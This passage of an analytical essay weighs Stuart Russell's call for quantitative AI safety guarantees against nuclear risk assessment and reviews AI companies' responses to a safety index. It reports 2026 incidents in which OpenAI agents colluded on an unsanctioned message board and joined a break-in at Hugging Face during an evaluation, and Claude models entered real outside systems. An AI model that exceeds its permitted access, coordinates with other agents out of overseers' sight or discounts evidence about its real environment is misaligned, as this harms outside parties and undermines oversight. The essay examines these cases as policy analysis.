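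Dickson's objection matters more for some harms than for others. Two of Russell's red lines are that an AI system must not copy itself without permission or break into other computers. Both concern events inside machines whose rules people wrote, so proving that a system won't cross them is hard but imaginable. A DNA synthesizer that refuses every sequence on a list is also within reach, because it only has to compare strings of letters, but proving that every sequence it accepts is harmless would require biological knowledge we don't have. People could lose control of AI by technical routes, such as a stolen password, or by social ones, such as an employee whom the system persuades to help it. Nobody has a mathematical model of how that employee would behave. Proofs could therefore close some routes, but they can't yet establish the overall probability of losing control.

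### Numbers that rest on judgement

The nuclear industry can't establish its risk figures by testing either. Demonstrating the NRC's core damage goal by the rule of three would take 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, and commercial reactors worldwide have run for only about 20,000. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment instead. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs and how often each safeguard fails, and combine these estimates.

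NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation*, a 2025 review of NuScale's small reactor design, shows how much judgement this takes. The designers grouped everything that could go wrong inside the plant at full power under 11 starting events. The design had no operating history, so they took many failure rates from other plants. The reviewers had only limited confidence in the data for parts unique to the design, such as the emergency cooling valves, yet incomplete operation of that cooling system occurred in about 90% of the core damage scenarios. When the designers set every human-error probability to a pessimistic value, the estimated frequency of core damage rose 2.8 times and that of a large release 6.4 times. Their published uncertainty range covered uncertainty in the inputs but not in the model itself, and the reviewers warned that the true uncertainty could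 be larger.

Past accidents are another reason for caution. Five power reactors have melted down since 1979: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, more than ten times the average estimate for operating US reactors, although designs and the quality of regulation varied widely. The three at Fukushima failed together because one tsunami disabled their safeguards.

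If "guarantee" means a proven limit, Russell is asking AI companies for a certainty that the nuclear industry only appears to have. But the NRC doesn't treat its estimates as proofs. *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (Borchardt, 2010) explains that risk assessment is meant to complement the traditional engineering rules, which require safety margins and several layers of defence whatever the estimate. The NuScale reviewers likewise used the figures mainly to find weak points, and they accepted the very low total as a sign of deliberate effort to remove the faults of earlier designs. A nuclear regulator gets a written model that its own engineers can examine in detail. By that standard, Russell's complaint that the executives can't justify their numbers is reasonable, even if the figure of one in a hundred million is not.

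AI researchers are a long way from having such a model, and demanding numbers could make things worse by encouraging people to invent them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. It cites estimates that run from 99.99%, by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Some estimates count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, says that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". A company under legal pressure could present a gut feeling as a risk of one in a hundred million, and no observation would distinguish that from one in a hundred thousand. Requiring companies to justify their figures helps only if a regulator has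 the staff and the legal power to reject a bad justification.

### Attempts to measure AI risk

Some researchers have started to build models that a regulator could examine. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), working with the French nonprofit SaferAI, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. Human experts and language models simulating experts made these estimates from AI systems' scores on two hacking benchmarks. The researchers then ran simulations that sampled repeatedly from the range of estimates, so the results reflected the experts' uncertainty. They found that AI made attacks more effective, faster and wider in reach, though how it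 did so varied between the attack models.

Cybercrime risk is easier to estimate than loss of control because there is a long record of past attacks to start from. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to cover risks without such a record by borrowing the nuclear method. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and record the assumptions behind every estimate. The result is still expert opinion, but other experts can dispute it line by line. Neither this method nor the one used for cybercrime yields a justified upper limit on the risk.

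European rules are less demanding than Russell's standard. Companies that voluntarily sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commit to estimating the probability and severity of several large-scale risks, including loss of control, and to deciding in advance how much risk they will accept. The estimates may be qualitative, and the companies write their own criteria. The Future of Life Institute went a little further in the December 2025 Index. It advised Anthropic to replace loosely defined criteria with quantitative thresholds tied to risk, but did not say what the thresholds should be.

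### A limit that amounts to a ban

Nobody can currently show that an AI system more capable than people would stay under Russell's limit, so a law imposing that limit would in effect ban such systems. Some supporters accept this. Tegmark argues in his talk that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is illegal in the United States.

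The comparison with drugs supports having a rule, but not Russell's number. By the rule of three, if 3,000 patients take a medicine in a trial and none has a given side effect, fewer than about one patient in 1,000 will suffer it. Regulators approve medicines on evidence of that strength and keep monitoring them after launch. This is reasonable because they can withdraw a medicine that turns out to be harmful. People could not, by definition, withdraw an AI system after losing control of it, so it makes sense to ask for much stronger evidence in advance.

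The FAR.AI speaker objected that verified software is no substitute for generally capable AI, partly because it is uncompetitive. Being uncompetitive is a reason for one company not to adopt the standard alone, but it is a weaker objection to a law that binds every company, provided that other countries do the same.

The standard need not ban weaker systems. Axios reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems are incapable of causing a loss of control. A company could argue that its model is safe because it lacks the necessary abilities, which is easier than proving that a highly capable model will behave safely. That argument still would not establish a risk as low as one in a hundred million, because tests can miss abilities, and it would weaken as models become more capable.

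### What the 2026 incidents show

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

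Existing safeguards failed in all of these cases. No company had offered a quantitative guarantee, so the cases can't show that guarantees are impossible, but they do show how easily the assumptions behind one could fail. A calculation that treated 1,200 agents as separate would have multiplied small probabilities as if they were independent, when they were not. A proof that a model can't reach the outside world from a sealed network would still have been correct, but useless, once someone had connected the network to the internet. To stay under Russell's limit, a company that relied on the seal alone would have to keep mistakes like this that could lead to a loss of control to less than one in a hundred million years.

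However, the barriers that failed were mostly network connections and separations between programs. People designed these and know the rules they follow, which makes them far easier to prove things about than biology or human behaviour.

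## How have the companies responded?

The companies have said little publicly about the Index, and none of the replies that news outlets printed addresses Russell's point about guarantees. Their conduct is more informative, though the evidence from it is mixed.

### Replies to the press

When the first edition appeared in December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not answer TIME's requests for comment, and the magazine could not reach Zhipu AI.

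In July 2025, FLI and SaferAI published their assessments of the companies on the same day. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that "these recent reports" left out some of the company's safety work, and that its approach "extends well beyond what's captured". Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) presented this as a reply to SaferAI, but the plural "reports" suggests that the spokesperson meant both. The objection is fair, since the index can grade only what companies disclose. But Google DeepMind could have supplied the missing information in FLI's survey, which it had not returned that summer.

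*AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025) reports that three companies replied in December 2025. OpenAI said it shared its safety frameworks, evaluations and research, invested heavily in safety research and "rigorously" tested its models. Google DeepMind promised to "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". xAI sent what seemed to be an automated message, "Legacy media lies". Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond. OpenAI's remark about testing came closest to answering Russell's request, in that edition of the index, for proof that the risk is low, but he argues that testing can't provide such proof.

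Mistral, which came last in July 2026, made the most substantial objection. It told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Mistral argued that businesses using these models can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

The complaint has some merit. Companies score higher on one indicator if they stop users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once users have their own copy. But Mistral also received Fs for its safety framework and governance, and a company with open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Z.ai also produces open models, as AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* notes, and it got a C- for current harms, where Mistral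 got an F. Mistral's approach would also make Russell's guarantee harder to give, because a developer can't put a limit on the harm from versions of its model that other people have altered.

### Who answers the survey

The table shows which companies returned FLI's survey in the last three editions, according to the reports of July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. A dash means the company was not graded in that edition.

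| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | No | No |
| Mistral | – | – | No |
| Total | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he pointed out that more than half of them now take part, although there was almost no interest at first. Participation grew in 2025 but has not grown since. Companies also earn credit for answering, so some may answer to improve their grade. No one outside the companies has confirmed his claim about their internal discussions.

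Whistleblowing policies offer a better test, because FLI asked for something specific. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full policy, and Hardin gave this as one reason it had overtaken Google DeepMind. The policy can't explain all of OpenAI's overall lead of 0.34. In governance, the domain that covers whistleblowing, OpenAI scored a C- and Google DeepMind a D. Those grades are less than one point apart, so the domain contributed less than 1.0 ÷ 6 = 0.17 to the lead. OpenAI also did better on its safety framework, and it had tested its models with their safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI published the policy only after journalists had revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, so the Index did not prompt the publication.

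The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their policies. Anthropic promised to do so in the next edition of the Index, and had published its policy by July 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed only some details, and xAI had published nothing. Anthropic may have acted for reasons other than FLI's advice. Publishing a policy also doesn't guarantee that a company treats its staff well. FLI reports that reviewers found the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta inconsistent with their policies, and that Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

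### Have companies backed away from their commitments?

The Future of Life Institute published Russell's comment for the July 2026 edition in full. In it, he said companies had "backed away" from their commitment to release new systems only with safety measures that matched the systems' capabilities. He said the companies were now "planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

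The first accusation is largely correct. The table compares earlier commitments with the changes the July 2026 reviewers identified. The earlier commitments from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta come from the first versions of their frameworks, dated December 2023, May 2024 and February 2025 respectively.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Change by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release if a model's abilities outran its safeguards | Will only consider a pause, depending on what competitors do |
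| OpenAI | Release no model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards | May adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold, or take other precautions, if a model neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready | Has in effect voided the commitment |
| Meta | Release no model at the "high" risk level and stop developing any at "critical" | Has weakened the commitment |

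Anthropic's change drew the most attention. Its old policy required it to stop training past a set level of ability unless it was sure that the model was safe, a rule that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls a binary trigger. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 24 February, removed that rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. However, Anthropic turned some future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting models from theft.

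Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some conclude no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The person who led the work on the new policy replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also concedes that people could easily have thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. So Anthropic may have kept to the letter of its policy, but the pledge protected the public only while the company chose to keep it.

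Russell's second accusation goes too far. None of the four companies has published a plan to release a system that it knows to be unsafe. The version of OpenAI's framework that reviewers graded in July 2026 still called for a halt to development at its "critical" level. The graded version of Google DeepMind's framework called for a response when a model crosses a critical threshold, namely a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. AFP reported that Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations in April 2026 because the model could expose security flaws.

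The companies have left themselves room to go ahead with weaker safeguards if their rivals do, and it is unclear who inside a company could prevent this. The July 2026 reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind has not made clear which internal body could halt a release against its executives' wishes.

### Why the companies say they can't stop alone

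Anthropic mainly argues that a careful company makes the world less safe if it pauses AI development alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* includes a passage from the new policy, which says that developers with "the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

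The argument is plausible for a company that is more careful than its rivals, but any company can make it, and each judges its own carefulness. If all of them tie their safeguards to what others do, the least careful one sets the standard for everyone. Four of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had no published safety framework, so the others could claim an excuse as soon as one of those four built a sufficiently dangerous model. Anthropic has a partial remedy. According to GovAI, the company promises to match a competitor's safeguards when they are more effective than its own and cost about the same, so competition could raise standards as well as lower them.

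A joint pause would keep companies from falling behind one another, and by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had said they would support having that option. According to the Future of Life Institute, their support came with heavy conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

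The companies say that only collective rules would let them slow down, and how they treat proposed laws is a useful check on whether they mean it. In the December 2025 edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic as relatively supportive of state and international rules on AI safety, including SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws. A company might reasonably prefer one national law to fifty state ones, but if it opposes the proposed laws, it can't blame its weaker commitments entirely on a lack of regulation.

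### What they offer instead of a guarantee

Most of the companies' safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds. For example, if tests show that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company has to add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies of this general kind.

The frameworks contain many numbers, but none is a probability of harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance uses a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Meta sets numerical thresholds for scores on hacking tests but discloses none for chemical and biological weapons. xAI has benchmark thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of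 control, but the July 2026 reviewers found no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds entirely in words.

A threshold also concerns only what a model can do. Russell's question is about the probability of losing control, which depends as well on what the model tends to do, what it can access and how often the safeguards fail.

Anthropic's new risk reports come closer to answering Russell's question. GovAI explains that they assess the overall risk, which goes further than the technical documents companies already publish with each model. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. It gave this estimate in words, so nobody can compare it with a limit of one in a hundred million.

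Outsiders can at least challenge such a judgement. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. External reviews are useful. For example, METR reviewed the August 2026 report and concluded that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

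Google DeepMind requires a safety case above a critical threshold. This is closer in form to what Russell wants, since the developer has to argue that its system is safe. But the Future of Life Institute says the company applies its thresholds qualitatively throughout, so this process gives no probability of harm. The July 2026 reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had no internal or external audit mechanism to check such an argument.

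OpenAI told FLI that outsiders had finished testing its model only after "some period of broad internal use". FLI advised the company to assess the risks of internal use before it begins.
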